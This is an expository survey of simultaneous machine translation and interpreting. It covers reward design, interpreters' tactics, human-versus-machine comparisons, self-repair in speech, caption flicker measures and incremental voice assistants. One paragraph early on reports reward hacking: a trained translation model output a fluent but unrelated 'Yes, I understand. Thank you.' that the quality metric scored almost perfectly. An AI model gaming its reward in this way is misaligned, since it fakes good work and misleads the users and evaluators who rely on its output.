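The obvious reward combines quality and speed, but speed is much easier to improve, since the system only has to write sooner. Ouyang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Policy Optimization for Simultaneous Translation of Unbounded Speech*, therefore reward speed only when a sentence is good enough. They score quality with MetricX, another neural network, on a scale from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). Any sentence below −5 counts as ten seconds late, however quickly it came. The system produces 16 translations of each stretch of speech, and the reward for each is

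$$r = \bar{q} - \lambda\,\bar{l}$$

where q̄ and l̄ are its quality and delay relative to the other attempts, and λ is 0.5. Two constructed attempts at the minister's sentence show the effect:

| | Quality | Actual delay | Delay in the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The minister agreed..." | −9 | 1 s | 10 s |
| "The minister did not agree..." | −2 | 3 s | 3 s |

The quick version now loses on both counts. At a delay of about 1.5 seconds, this training improved COMET by up to seven points over a strong earlier system. Raising the cut-off to −3 made the system much slower, probably because it reached the required quality less often and so training pushed it less toward speed. Lowering the cut-off to −7 or −9 made translations faster but worse.

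A system can also learn to earn the reward without translating well, which is called reward hacking. In one of Ouyang and colleagues' trials, the speaker said "There is a technique element too" and the system wrote the Chinese for "Yes, I understand. Thank you." MetricX gave this an almost perfect score of −0.53 because the output was fluent and the program that matched it to the reference translation had to pair every sentence. A different matching program, which can leave a sentence unpaired and give it the worst score, fixed this case. But the final system did no better on BLEU, and an evaluation by the language model Gemini added to the suspicion that some of the improvement was not real. The training also slightly increased the risk of omissions.

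*SimPOTrans* (Tan, Ouchi and Sakti, 2026) rewards quality and penalises both repetition and translations that depart too far from the speaker's word order. The reward does not include speed, but a translation that follows the speaker's order can still be prompt because it seldom has to wait for a later word.

Their system also did better on COMET and MetricX but worse on BLEU, which they attribute instead to word order. In one example, a Chinese translation that kept closer to the English order conveyed the main meaning but scored 30.8 on BLEU, against 54.2 for one with the usual Chinese order. This is plausible, since BLEU counts matching word sequences. Without human ratings, however, it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from word order and how much from reward hacking.

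*CRESiST* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the nonsense problem by separating timing from wording. During training the translation is fixed, and a small network proposes when to write each word, in steps of 400 milliseconds. A larger model then scores the proposal by how well it could have predicted each word from the audio so far, with a bonus for writing several words in a row. If the translation contains "did not agree" and the proposal puts "did" before the speaker has said "nicht", the larger model will usually predict the word poorly, which lowers the score. The system cannot raise its score by writing "Yes, I understand" because it does not choose the words.

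### Borrowing interpreters' tactics

Interpreters also save time by changing what they say. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* imitates this by adding four tactics to READ and WRITE. A language model can drop repetitions, false starts and fillers such as "uh". For example, "These are the morphology level, these are the morphology level embeddings" becomes, in German, "these are the embeddings at the morphology level". The model can also split a long sentence in two, so that "We got a graph with the right nodes" becomes, in German, "we got a graph. It had the right nodes". The other two tactics are summarising and using pronouns.

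The experiment used English conference talks. The prompt told the model how each tactic had affected quality and delay in earlier trials, and the model chose an action at each step. The table compares the combination of dropping and cutting with the "salami" technique, which splits a sentence into short pieces and translates them in order:

| English into | Salami: BLEU | Salami: delay | Dropping and cutting: BLEU | Dropping and cutting: delay |
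|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 57.2 | 2.52 s | 62.8 | 2.12 s |
| Japanese | 50.2 | 2.96 s | 55.3 | 2.61 s |
| German | 47.5 | 1.18 s | 50.0 | 1.18 s |

Quality improved in all three languages, but the delay fell only for Chinese and Japanese. Allowing all four tactics, including summarising, gave similar results.

A live system might not gain as much. The prompt includes the full source sentence and instructs the model to simulate processing it word by word. The first "these are the morphology level" is easy to recognize as a false start when the full sentence is available, but a live system might already have translated it by the time the speaker starts again. The main comparison also lacks a version of the same prompt with only READ and WRITE, so some of the improvement may come from the step-by-step prompting rather than the tactics.

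Another experiment isolates the effect of the tactics better by training the same translation model on the same 25,000 English sentences, paired with ordinary translations, salami translations or translations that used the tactics. The last kind gave the best BLEU and the shortest delay on both test sets, for Chinese and for German, though for German the delay was less than a hundredth of a second shorter than with salami translations. Overall, the tactics improve quality more reliably than they reduce delay.

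### Live systems against professional interpreters

Few studies have given interpreters and working systems the same speeches. Some studies compare interpreters with text translation instead. *Simultaneous Interpreting and AI Text-Mediated Output* (Ioannidis, 2026), for instance, compared the European Parliament's interpretation from English into Greek with the output of a text translation system, which does not have to decide when it has heard enough. Other studies compare only machines. In *EviSI* (2026), professional interpreters scored six commercial speech-to-speech translation systems, mainly to rank them against one another.

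Korybski, Figiel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimenting with Machine Interpreting in the PL-EN Language Pair*, compared two EU-accredited interpreters, two students in their final year of training and two commercial systems, all working live at the same event at the University of Warsaw in June 2025. The event had a Polish introduction, an English lecture and a discussion in both languages. Two evaluators counted the errors in three samples totalling about 2,070 words. The accredited interpreters made 11 errors, the students 27 and the systems 53 and 51.

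The count gives a clumsy phrase the same weight as a reversed meaning, but the examples suggest that weighting the errors differently would not have helped the machines. The Polish speaker was telling a story in which an American couple take a Japanese woman's child and the woman kills herself. One system produced "They receive the Japanese, the kids are coming back to America", and changed the woman to "he" partway through. The Polish verb can mean "receive" or "take away", and both human teams chose the right meaning. The other system began by reading a punctuation mark aloud as "Dot".

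The most detailed comparison is more recent and more favourable to machines. Ding (2026), in *Machine interpreting competitiveness*, tested five commercial systems in February 2026 against 14 professionals and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. They interpreted a prepared speech on AI by Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Two experienced conference interpreters, one of them Ding, judged the results together, from anonymised recordings and transcripts. A major error is one that distorts or leaves out a key message, and a minor error counts a fifth as much. The table shows the best system for each half of the two recordings:

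| | Speech, part 1 | Speech, part 2 | Interview, part 1 | Interview, part 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error score of the best system | 7.0 | 7.0 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Interpreters it outperformed, out of 26 | 22 | 21 | 3 | 10 |

The best system did better than most of the interpreters on the speech, but the professionals averaged 7.9 and 9.1 on the interview, well ahead of every system. In both cases, two of the five systems did worse than all 26 people.

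Planning alone may not explain the contrast. The comparison used only one speech and one interview, and the interview was faster and had two speakers. The interpreters also had no chance to prepare, which probably hurt their performance most on the dense prepared speech. Half of the human renderings, however, were made with the help of a live transcript, and the main pattern was the same without those renderings.

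Systems and interpreters with similar scores made different mistakes. In the second part of the speech, the best system made four major errors of meaning, while the eight best interpreters averaged 1.2. The system left out no minor details, but the interpreters left out about six each, as well as several items from lists. Fluent distortions may be riskier than omissions, because they can lead listeners to believe something false rather than just miss a detail. This is an inference from the kinds of error, since Ding did not test what listeners understood.

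Some of the remaining errors were failures of speech recognition. One system misrecognised engineering "leads" as "leaks" and produced a sentence about leaked information. Other errors came later in the process. When Amodei said that models were improving every few months and "that march has just been constant", four of the five systems treated "march" as the month. When he thanked the interviewer for having him and the interviewer replied "Not at all", one system joined the two remarks and produced a sentence thanking the interviewer for not making him attend in person. Waiting longer would not necessarily have prevented these errors, because the systems needed to recognise the words, use the context or detect a change of speaker.

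Neither study measured delay, so they cannot show whether machines time their output as well as interpreters do. Ding also scored only the final text on the screen, which the systems revised during the speech. If viewers read a wrong word before the system replaced it, the mistake did not count, whereas an interpreter's first attempt stays in the recording.

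## Correcting what has already been said

An interpreter who has said "The minister agreed" and then hears "nicht zugestimmt" ("did not agree") can only add a correction, such as "or rather, did not agree", so the audience hears both the mistake and the correction. A captioning system can replace the wrong word on the screen, sometimes before anyone has read it.

### How speakers correct themselves

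The best-known account of repair comes from people describing coloured dots. Levelt (1983), in *Monitoring and self-repair in speech*, recorded 53 Dutch speakers describing patterns of dots joined by lines, so that a listener could draw each pattern from the tape. The 2,809 descriptions contained 959 repairs. In one, the speaker said (in Dutch) "Go from left again to, uh..., from pink again to blue":

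| Step | What the speaker does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | realises that a word is wrong | "left" should have been "pink" |
| Interrupt | stops talking | three syllables later, after "again to" |
| Signal | indicates that there is a problem | "uh" |
| Correct | goes back and says it again | "from pink again to blue" |

Levelt argues that speakers notice errors by listening to themselves. They use the same mental processes as when they listen to other people, and compare what they hear with what they meant to say. They can also check words they have planned but not yet spoken, so they catch some errors before anyone hears them. The speaker who said "Then right, uh, grey" may have done this, but nothing changed after the "uh", so nobody can tell what the speaker was checking. A quarter of the repairs were hidden in this way.

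Speakers generally stopped as soon as they noticed a problem, but they tended to finish a word if it was correct. They broke off inside the problem word 23 per cent of the time when it was wrong and 7 per cent of the time when it was only imprecise. Levelt suggests that a speaker who cuts a word short is telling the listener that it was wrong.

The timing is probably more flexible than this. In *Theories of monitoring and the timing of repairs in spontaneous speech*, Blackmer and Mitton (1991) timed 1,525 repairs by 61 callers to a radio talk show. Many corrections came sooner after the interruption than Levelt's rule allows, which suggests that people can plan a correction while they are still talking. Interpreters would need this ability, since they seldom have time to stop and think.

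Speakers also miss many of their own errors. Levelt checked every colour word against the pictures and found 472 mistakes, of which the speakers had corrected 218, or 46 per cent. They corrected 57 per cent of the errors at the end of a phrase, but as few as 15 per cent of those earlier in one. He concludes that people pay more attention to their own speech towards the end of a phrase. Some speakers may also have misjudged a colour, taking pink for orange, for example. They would then have said what they meant and had no reason to correct it.

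### Listening to two voices

If Levelt is right, interpreters are at a disadvantage, because they check their own words with the same mental processes they need to follow the speaker. A German verb may arrive just as the interpreter finishes an English phrase, which is when people normally pay most attention to their own words.

The evidence is mixed on whether interpreters repair their speech less than other speakers do. Bakti and Bóna, in *Self-monitoring processes in simultaneous interpreting* (2017), studied professionals and trainees interpreting from English into Hungarian and found far fewer signs of self-monitoring than in ordinary spontaneous Hungarian. Dayter, in *Variation in non-fluencies in a corpus of simultaneous interpreting vs. non-interpreted English* (2020), found more repairs in English interpreted from Russian than in original English. The recordings came from United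 Nations events and from press conferences and interviews broadcast by the Russian channel RT. Both studies could be right, because politicians and officials speaking in public may correct themselves less than people in casual conversation.

Levelt's subjects knew what they meant before they described the dots, but an interpreter may have to speak before knowing what the speaker means. An interpreter may say "The minister agreed", exactly as intended, and learn that it is wrong only when the speaker says "nicht". Interpreters cannot detect such an error by listening to their own voice, so they have to compare the speaker's new words with a sentence they have already finished.

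Christelle Petite studied eight professional interpreters at four international conferences and distinguished two kinds of repair, as Şener Erkırtay explains in *Self-repair and motivation in legal and medical simultaneous interpreting* (2025). Interpreters make an "input-generated" repair when they realise from the incoming speech that they have departed from it, and an "output-generated" repair when they clarify their own wording for the audience. Correcting a wrong guess about a verb would be input-generated.

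Petite also used an adapted version of Levelt's categories, as Dayter did later. The figures are percentages of all repairs:

| Reason for the repair | Levelt: Dutch speakers | Petite: interpreters | Dayter: English speakers | Dayter: interpreters into English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording correct but not quite suitable | 30 | 27.7 | 39.1 | 24.4 |
| Error | 42 | 31.9 | 43.5 | 50.9 |
| Different message | 1 | 11.7 | 4.3 | 6.6 |
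| Hidden, or begun in mid-word | 25 | 28.6 | 13 | 18.1 |

The only statistically reliable difference between Dayter's two groups is that interpreters made a smaller share of their repairs to improve wording that was already correct. Dayter suggests that finding more suitable wording is more the speaker's responsibility than the interpreter's. The columns are otherwise hard to compare because Petite's interpreters had received materials in advance, and because the last row combines repairs that Levelt counted as hidden with others that start in the middle of a word.

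The interpreters changed the message in their repairs more often than Levelt's speakers did. Some of these changes may have corrected wrong predictions after the interpreter heard more of the speech, but the categories cannot show this because they describe only how the wording changed, not what the interpreter had heard by then.

Dayter also reports that interpreters repaired 94 per cent of their audible stumbles and original speakers 95 per cent. The stumbles were mispronounced or unfinished words, drawn-out sounds and false starts, so these figures do not mean that interpreters catch nearly all their mistakes. A fluent "agreed" in place of "did not agree" would not count, since nothing in the English sounds wrong. Levelt's 46 per cent is more relevant here because he checked fluent words against the pictures, but describing dots is much easier than interpreting a speech.

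### Errors that sound right

Interpreters seem least likely to notice errors that come from misunderstanding the speaker. Zhao and Lin, in *The roles of language proficiency, working memory, and anxiety*, studied students interpreting from English into Chinese, their native language. The students were good at noticing and repairing errors of vocabulary, grammar and pronunciation, but struggled with what the paper calls conceptual errors, which come from misunderstanding the source. Students with a larger working memory noticed and repaired more errors overall and were better at repairing conceptual errors. Anxiety made conceptual errors harder to repair.

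Conceptual errors can also be very common. Zhao, Cai and Dong (2023), in *Speech errors in consecutive interpreting*, counted the errors that 53 final-year students made with a ten-minute English speech about computer technology:

| Type of error | Errors per 1,000 Chinese characters |
|---|---|
| Conceptual | 9.4 |
| Vocabulary | 7.2 |
| Grammar | 5.5 |
| Pronunciation | 0.4 |

At the average length of the students' versions, this comes to about two dozen misunderstandings each. For example, when the speaker complained that devices "start getting fatter and fatter and fatter", one student said that their features would become more and more diverse. The Chinese sentence makes sense and fits a talk about technology. If Levelt is right, the student would have noticed nothing to correct while self-monitoring, because the words matched what the student believed the speaker meant.

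Students with better English made fewer conceptual errors, as did those with a larger working memory. Zhao and colleagues also cite research by Mingxia Shen and Junying Liang, who found that professionals were more likely than students to correct errors of meaning and grammar. Professionals may therefore miss fewer misunderstandings than these students did.

Both groups of students interpreted consecutively. Zhao and colleagues chose this method partly because simultaneous interpreters often make mistakes by translating a sentence too early, and these mistakes would have complicated the results. The figures therefore don't include errors such as a premature "agreed".

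A premature guess should be easier to notice than a misunderstanding, because the speaker's next words contradict it. If an interpreter has said "agreed", the speaker says "nicht" a second or two later, but an interpreter who has misunderstood "fatter" may never hear anything that reveals the mistake. The contradiction helps only if the interpreter is still listening closely enough to hear "nicht" and remembers saying "agreed".

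### When interpreters leave a mistake alone

An interpreter may notice an error and still not correct it. The interpreters Van Besien studied did not correct most of their approximations, perhaps because it was not worth the time. A correction such as "or rather, did not agree" takes about two seconds at a normal speaking rate, while the speaker carries on. The interpreter then has more to remember, which may make the next sentence worse.

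Interpreters can also correct themselves less noticeably. Şener Erkırtay's review mentions approximation, in which they move closer to the original without interrupting the flow, as when one of Van Besien's interpreters followed "studied" with "adopted". In delayed repair, the interpreter leaves an imprecise word and improves it later, for instance when the speaker repeats the point. Some researchers also list "no repair" as a separate choice.

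Whether to make a correction is partly a matter of personal style. Dayter borrows Fred Van Besien and Chris Meuleman's distinction between "lean" interpreters, who speak fluently and avoid corrections, and "abundant" ones, who explain and correct more. Dayter thinks the same interpreter may use either style, depending on whether the occasion calls for a smooth performance or more explanation. These styles are a plausible explanation of Dayter's results, but the recordings do not show what the interpreters noticed or why they kept quiet.

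Professional convention may also affect how openly interpreters admit an error. Magnifico and Defrancq (2019), in *Self-repair as a norm-related strategy in simultaneous interpreting*, studied repairs in English and Dutch interpretations of French speeches from 2008. They expected women to make more repairs than men because, in theory, women follow professional norms more closely, and they found that gender influenced the use of repairs. Women working into English also used significantly more editing terms than men. These are words that signal a repair, such as "sorry" or "I mean". There was no significant difference in Dutch, although women working into Dutch also seemed to use apologies. If gender affected how many errors interpreters noticed, the pattern would probably be similar in both languages, so the difference in editing terms looks more like a matter of convention.

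Other interpreters rarely use editing terms. Dayter found one in the interpreted English and two in the original English, all versions of "sorry". In another collection of European Parliament speeches, between 22 and 37 per cent of unfinished words in English had an editing term. Interpreters who are short of time may say only the right word and leave listeners to work out what it replaces.

This usually works for a word that was only vague, such as "modify" at the railway meeting. But if the interpreter says "agreed" when the minister refused, the next sentence may not correct the impression, so it is worth taking two seconds to fix the mistake.

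### What listeners make of a correction

Levelt and Cutler (1983) write in *Prosodic marking in speech repair* that a speaker has to make clear that something was wrong, where it was, and how to fix it. Speakers can help by saying the correction in a noticeably different tone. When speakers described dots, the editing term and the first word of the correction almost always gave listeners enough information to connect the correction to the original sentence.

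Listeners to an interpreter also need to know who made the mistake. Interpreters say "I" to mean the speaker, so "The minister agreed, sorry, did not agree" could sound as if the speaker had got it wrong. In a political debate, the speaker might seem careless or appear to be changing position. Saying "Correction from the interpreter" would avoid the ambiguity, but it takes longer and draws attention to the interpreter.

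There is little direct evidence on whether corrections lower listeners' trust in an interpreter by revealing mistakes or raise it by showing that the interpreter is checking. Şener Erkırtay asked seven final-year students to interpret a medical and a legal speech from English into Turkish, then listen to their recordings and rate themselves. The number of repairs was unrelated to their ratings. Seven students' ratings of themselves cannot show how an audience would react, especially since their most frequent type of repair was repeating words, not correcting them.

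Trust might also depend on what the audience can check. A listener who understands some German may notice that the interpreter left out a "nicht", and would probably think worse of the interpreter for not correcting it. Someone who depends entirely on the interpretation learns of the mistake only if the interpreter mentions it.

### Replacing the text on the screen

Captioning systems can correct themselves by re-translation. Each time more speech arrives, the system translates everything it has heard of the sentence so far and replaces the draft on the screen. It can use an ordinary translation model, and if it makes each draft independently of the earlier ones, the last draft is as good as if it had waited for the whole sentence.

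If the system reprocesses a ten-word sentence from the start after every new word, it processes 55 words in total instead of ten. A more serious drawback is flicker. Words change or move while people are reading them, and a reader may have to go back to the start of a line that looked finished.

Researchers measure flicker by normalised erasure, the number of words withdrawn divided by the length of the final translation. If y<sup>(1)</sup> to y<sup>(m)</sup> are the successive drafts and LCP is the number of words that two drafts share from the beginning before they first differ, then

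$$NE = \frac{1}{|y^{(m)}|} \sum_{i=2}^{m} \Big( |y^{(i-1)}| - \mathrm{LCP}\big(y^{(i-1)},\, y^{(i)}\big) \Big)$$

Suppose the speaker says "Er wird das Angebot nicht annehmen" ("He will not accept the offer"), and the screen shows "He will", then "He will accept" and finally "He will not accept the offer". The second draft only adds a word. The third keeps "He will" but puts "not" where "accept" was, so "accept" counts as withdrawn even though it reappears one place later. Dividing this one withdrawn word by the six words in the final translation gives a normalised erasure of 1/6, or about 0.17.

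This is a low figure for a complete reversal of meaning. Other constructed examples show how little the measure depends on what the viewer was led to believe:

| Successive drafts | Words withdrawn | Normalised erasure | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He will" / "He will accept" / "He will not accept the offer" | 1 of 6 | 0.17 | the meaning was reversed |
| "He will" / "He will take" / "He will accept the offer" | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | a harmless change of verb |
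| "He will" / "He will accept the offer" / "He will not accept the offer" | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | the same reversal, with more words on screen |
| "He will" / "He will accept the offer", although the speaker said "not" | 0 of 5 | 0 | the mistake stayed |

Under normalised erasure, the harmless change in the second row counts for more than the reversal in the first, and the worst outcome, in the last row, gets a perfect score of zero. A system that never changes its output, such as one using wait-k, always scores zero, however many wrong guesses it makes. Normalised erasure therefore has to be used with a measure of translation quality. Measuring only the final text is not enough either, because the first and third rows would get full marks and the false draft shown before the final text would not count.

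The measure also does not account for how long the wrong version stays on the screen. Few people will read "accept" if it appears for a fifth of a second, but most will if it stays for five seconds. A better measure of harm would count only changes that affect the meaning and weight each one by how long the wrong version was visible.

### Holding words back until they settle

A common way to reduce flicker is to hide the last few words of each draft, which are the most likely to change, until the sentence is complete. If the system hides one word, the drafts in the first row of the table appear as "He", "He will" and then the full sentence, so viewers never see the false "accept". In the third row, the system would have to hide three words, because hiding one would still leave "He will accept the" on the screen.

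Each word then appears only after the draft has grown by that many more words. If the translation grows at the speaker's pace, which was 156 words a minute in the European Parliament speeches, waiting for three more words adds a little over a second. The delay is longer when the system has nothing to add because it is waiting for a verb.

As with wait-k, no fixed number suits every sentence. In the draft "He will accept the offer from the bank in Geneva", "accept" is the eighth word from the end, so hiding it means hiding the last eight words. That would add about three seconds, even in sentences without a late "not". Holding back the last words also did much worse than the trained confidence rule in Hoang and Axelrod's German tests.

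Another method, local agreement, uses the drafts themselves to decide what is ready. The system shows only the words that two successive drafts have in common from the start. With the original example, this gives:

| Update | New draft | Words shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "He will" | none |
| 2 | "He will accept" | "He will" |
| 3 | "He will not accept the offer" | "He will" |
| End of sentence | "He will not accept the offer" | "He will not accept the offer" |

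If a system shows a word only after two successive drafts agree on it, every word has to wait for at least one more update. This adds two seconds if the system updates every two seconds, and about a third of a second if it updates every 320 milliseconds. Requiring three drafts to agree doubles the extra delay. Unlike hiding a fixed number of words, this method can release a long stretch of text quickly when the drafts agree and hold back a short one when they don't.

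Agreement between two drafts is limited evidence that they are right, because the same model produced both from nearly the same speech. The model might write "He will accept" after both "Er wird das" and "Er wird das Angebot", and local agreement would then release the wrong verb. With the Chinese news sentence in *STACL*, a model that predicts "concerned" after eight words may well predict it again after nine, and only the tenth would show that the word should be "dissatisfied". Frequent updates make this worse because less new speech arrives between drafts.

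A system can treat the agreed words as final and start every later draft with them. This eliminates flicker, but the system can no longer correct a mistake by replacing the text, and the method becomes another policy for deciding when to WRITE. A less strict system can keep revising and use agreement only to delay the first appearance of a word.

### Captions can change, speech cannot

A caption becomes a commitment only when someone reads it, because until then the system can change it unnoticed. A viewer who reads "He will accept" and looks down to take notes may miss the correction to "He will not accept". Viewers who look back see the right sentence, but nothing tells them that it has changed. In Levelt and Cutler's terms, they get the correct version without learning that there was a fault or where it was.

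A system could highlight the words it has changed or briefly cross out the old ones. It would have to mark only the changes that matter, because marking every change from "take" to "accept" would make an already flickering screen more distracting. To identify the changes that matter, the system would have to judge whether the old draft could have misled someone, and it cannot do that by comparing the words alone.

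Speech cannot be replaced once the audience has heard it. If a synthetic voice read out every new draft of a translation, the audience would hear "He will, he will accept, he will not accept the offer". Many speech-to-speech systems, such as SimulU, avoid this by speaking only the words that they predict won't change. This prevents some mistakes but gives the system no way to correct one it has already spoken.

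It is unclear whether any speech-to-speech system from 2025 or 2026 deliberately corrects itself aloud. *Redefining Machine Simultaneous Interpretation* borrowed tactics from human interpreters, but saying "or rather" was not one of them. The revisions in Ding's comparison were to on-screen text.

Much of what a spoken repair needs already exists. While speaking, the system can keep re-translating the sentence and compare each new draft with what it has already said. Suppose it has said "The minister agreed" and the new draft is "The minister did not agree to the Commission's proposal yesterday". The two first differ after "minister", so the system could restart there and say "or rather, did not agree to the Commission's proposal yesterday". Some dialogue systems can already revoke an interpretation internally, but a spoken repair also has to tell the listener what has changed.

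Deciding when to do this is harder. Most differences between drafts are harmless, and correcting every one aloud would make the translation hard to follow. Like interpreters, who let approximations stand, the system would have to ignore a change from "accepted" to "approved", but it would have to interrupt itself to restore a missing "not". It would also share the weakness that Zhao and Lin found in students. If the model makes the same error in interpreting the speech every time, the new draft will match the old one and the system will find nothing to correct.

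A good test would use pairs of sentences that differ only in a late word, like the two versions of the Chinese news sentence. Researchers could count how many wrong guesses the system corrects, how long each correction takes, and how often it interrupts itself unnecessarily. They would also need to ask listeners what the speaker had said, since an accurate correction helps little if people remember only the first version.

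## Voice assistants that start replying before the user has finished

Interpreters talk while the speaker is talking, but a voice assistant normally has to wait for its turn and then has very little time to reply. In conversation, one person typically starts about 200 milliseconds after the other stops, according to *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015). *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer estimate, from 24 languages, of 59 milliseconds on average.

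### Planning an answer while listening

People need much longer than that to prepare what they say. In the experiments Levinson and Torreira review, people took about 600 milliseconds to name a picture with one word and about 1,500 to start describing a simple scene in a sentence. In their telephone recordings, an uninterrupted stretch of speech lasted 1,680 milliseconds on average. To answer a stretch of that length with a full sentence after the usual gap, a listener would have to start planning about 380 milliseconds in, when the speaker had said only a word or two.

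People also usually reply too soon to have prepared an answer and then waited for silence. A listener needs about 200 milliseconds to tell a silence from the brief closure in a consonant such as "t", and another 350 to choose between two prepared answers. That adds up to 550 milliseconds, but between 70 and 82 per cent of responses come within 500. Levinson and Torreira conclude that listeners work out early what kind of answer the speaker wants, prepare it, and hold it back until the melody and grammar of the last words show that the turn is ending.

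Later experiments largely support this, as Meyer (2023) explains in *Timing in Conversation*. In one, people answered a quiz question about 300 milliseconds sooner when the decisive clue, "007", came in the middle of the question instead of at the end. Even with the early clue, they took 650 milliseconds on average, probably because listening interferes with planning. People also don't always plan as early as they could. In conversation they can start with an easy word such as "Well", and they often talk at the same time. They may also have more time to plan than average turn lengths suggest. When researchers joined up the fragments of turns in a small set of German conversations, the average turn grew from two seconds to six.

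### Telling a pause from the end of a turn

Many voice assistants treat a fixed period without speech as the end of the user's turn. Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, simulated this rule with recordings of Turkish video calls. The recordings contained 578 ends of turns and 633 pauses after which the same person continued. An assistant would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn to interrupt at no more than one in ten of these pauses. Between people, gaps of 0.7 seconds or more tend to come before a refusal or another unwelcome answer, so such an assistant might sound reluctant as well as slow.

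The alternative is to predict whether the user's turn is over. Bayrak and colleagues trained a small language model whose vocabulary includes a marker for a change of speaker. After each word, the model gives a probability that this marker comes next. When the user falls silent, the assistant waits briefly and replies if the probability is high enough. Otherwise it waits until a longer timeout expires.

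At the same rate of interruptions, this saved only about 0.09 seconds. The words were a weak guide. Given one finished turn and one pause, the model gave the finished turn the higher score 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A multilingual detector that developers already use in voice agents did so 54 per cent of the time. People often pause after a clause that would have made a complete turn. But these turns came from informal calls between people, and a request to an assistant may have a clearer ending.

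Systems can also use other cues. In the Turkish recordings, how long the person had been speaking was about as informative as the words, and combining the two worked better than using either alone. *Multimodal Voice Activity Projection for Social Robot Mediation* (2026) describes voice activity projection, which uses the sound of a conversation to predict who will be speaking over the next moments, so that a system can prepare a reply early. *Souffleur* (2026), a display for spoken conversations with an AI agent, uses an OpenAI model that waits longer when the user sounds mid-thought. In its test runs, the agent made its first sound 0.7 to 1.3 seconds after the user finished.

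No detector can be right every time. If a user says "Book me a table for Friday" and stops, the recording up to that point may be the same whether the user has finished or is about to add "no, Saturday", just as the two versions of the Chinese news sentence were identical until the last word. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) tests detectors on continuous recordings. If a speaker resumes after a gap of 0.3 to 2 seconds, the paper counts a response in the gap as undesirable but not as an error, because the right decision depended on what the speaker did next.

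### Adding, revoking and committing

Since some early guesses will be wrong, an assistant needs a way to undo the work it has based on them. *A General, Abstract Model of Incremental Dialogue Processing* (Schlangen and Skantze, 2009) describes a dialogue system as a network of modules. One recognises words, others work out what the words mean and decide what to do, and another speaks. A module can add a hypothesis, revoke it, or commit to it, after which the module will not revoke it.

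Each hypothesis carries a confidence score and links to the hypotheses it came from. If the speech recogniser adds "four" but the next sounds show the word was "forty", the recogniser revokes "four". The other modules then use the links to find and withdraw anything they built on "four".

Here is how such a system might handle "Book me a table for Friday... no, Saturday":

| The user says | Speech recogniser | Understanding | Decision |
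|---|---|---|---|
| "Book me a table for" | adds the words | adds "book a table" | adds a plan to book, with no day |
| "Friday" | adds "Friday" | adds "day: Friday" | drafts a Friday booking and a reply |
| (pause) | no change | no change | keeps both drafts private |
| "no" | adds "no" | lowers its confidence in Friday | keeps waiting |
| "Saturday" | adds "Saturday" | revokes Friday, adds Saturday | revokes both drafts and makes new ones |
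| (longer silence) | commits to the words | commits to Saturday | books Saturday and tells the user |

The recogniser keeps "Friday" because the user did say it. The system changes only its interpretation and everything it built on that interpretation. The user never finds out that the system had prepared for Friday.

If the system had said "A table for Friday" during the pause, the change to Saturday would clash with what it had already told the user. Schlangen and Skantze propose that such a clash can trigger a self-correction, such as "sorry, Saturday". If the system had also sent the booking, it would have to cancel it.

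A voice system can respond quickly even if it commits to words late. Schlangen and Skantze built a system that takes down dictated numbers. Its recogniser commits to words only after two seconds of silence, but the other modules start working with the provisional words at once. The system could give a backchannel, a short signal such as "uh-huh" that shows attention without taking the turn, within about 200 milliseconds. Systems with a simple silence threshold typically needed at least 750 milliseconds.

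Language models fit this scheme less easily. Kennington, Lison and Schlangen (2025), in *Prior Lessons of Incremental Dialogue and Robot Action Management*, point out that a standard language model can only add to its text, not revoke part of it. A model that receives the whole request can interpret "Friday, no, Saturday" correctly, but if the recogniser corrects an earlier word, the system has to run the model again on the new text. Rerunning the model doesn't undo anything the system has already said or done. In their example, a robot mishears "green" as "gray", sets off towards the wrong box and starts to say "okay, I'm on my way to move the gray box". If the correction comes before the robot says the colour, it can change both the sentence and its direction.

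### Drafts that the user never hears

Many recent systems prepare a reply during a pause without revealing it to the user. *Voice-Light* (2026) can start drafting a reply, including its audio, after about 160 milliseconds of probable silence. It plays the audio only after checking the draft against the final transcript. It keeps the draft if only the punctuation or capitalization has changed, but discards it if the words have changed. For example, it would discard a draft based on "Friday" if the user added "no, Saturday".

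Voice-Light also tracks which audio the user's browser has played and adds only that audio to the conversation history. Otherwise, the system might later treat a discarded sentence as something the user had heard.

If a user keeps talking after an answer is ready, *Jarvis* (2026), an agent for group conversations, adds the new words to the question and generates the answer again. If someone asks a new question, it drops any speech waiting to play and stops any already playing, though people may have heard part of it by then.

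*Decode Before You Hear* (2026) presents a method that starts even earlier, drafting the model's next output before the corresponding audio arrives. It then keeps whatever part of the draft still fits what the user said. Without drafting, generating the output alone took between 417 and 1,089 milliseconds after the audio arrived. Across four models, drafting cut the delay before a response by 73 per cent on average and almost never changed the output.

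Preparation saves more time when the assistant needs a tool (another program, such as a flight search). In *Heartbeat Thinking* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), the system reasons and calls tools while the user is still speaking, and lets a search finish even if more words arrive. On one benchmark, it reduced the mean delay before the final response by 36.4 per cent compared with a method that processes speech in fixed windows. Its effect on answer quality varied between benchmarks.

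Discarding a draft wastes only computation, provided that the draft has had no effect outside the system. Looking up available tables for Friday does no harm if the user wants Saturday, but booking one may cost the user a deposit. *Speculative Interaction Agents* (2026) has a separate procedure for sensitive tool calls, and for calls that turn out to be wrong because the system had heard only part of the request. *Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes a test in which a user changes a condition late in a request and researchers check whether any action outside the system went through before the correction took effect.

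### Listening and speaking at once

A telephone is full-duplex because people can talk and listen at the same time, which they can't do on a half-duplex two-way radio. Full-duplex speech models process incoming sound while they are talking, so they can stop when the user interrupts or say "mm" without taking over the conversation.

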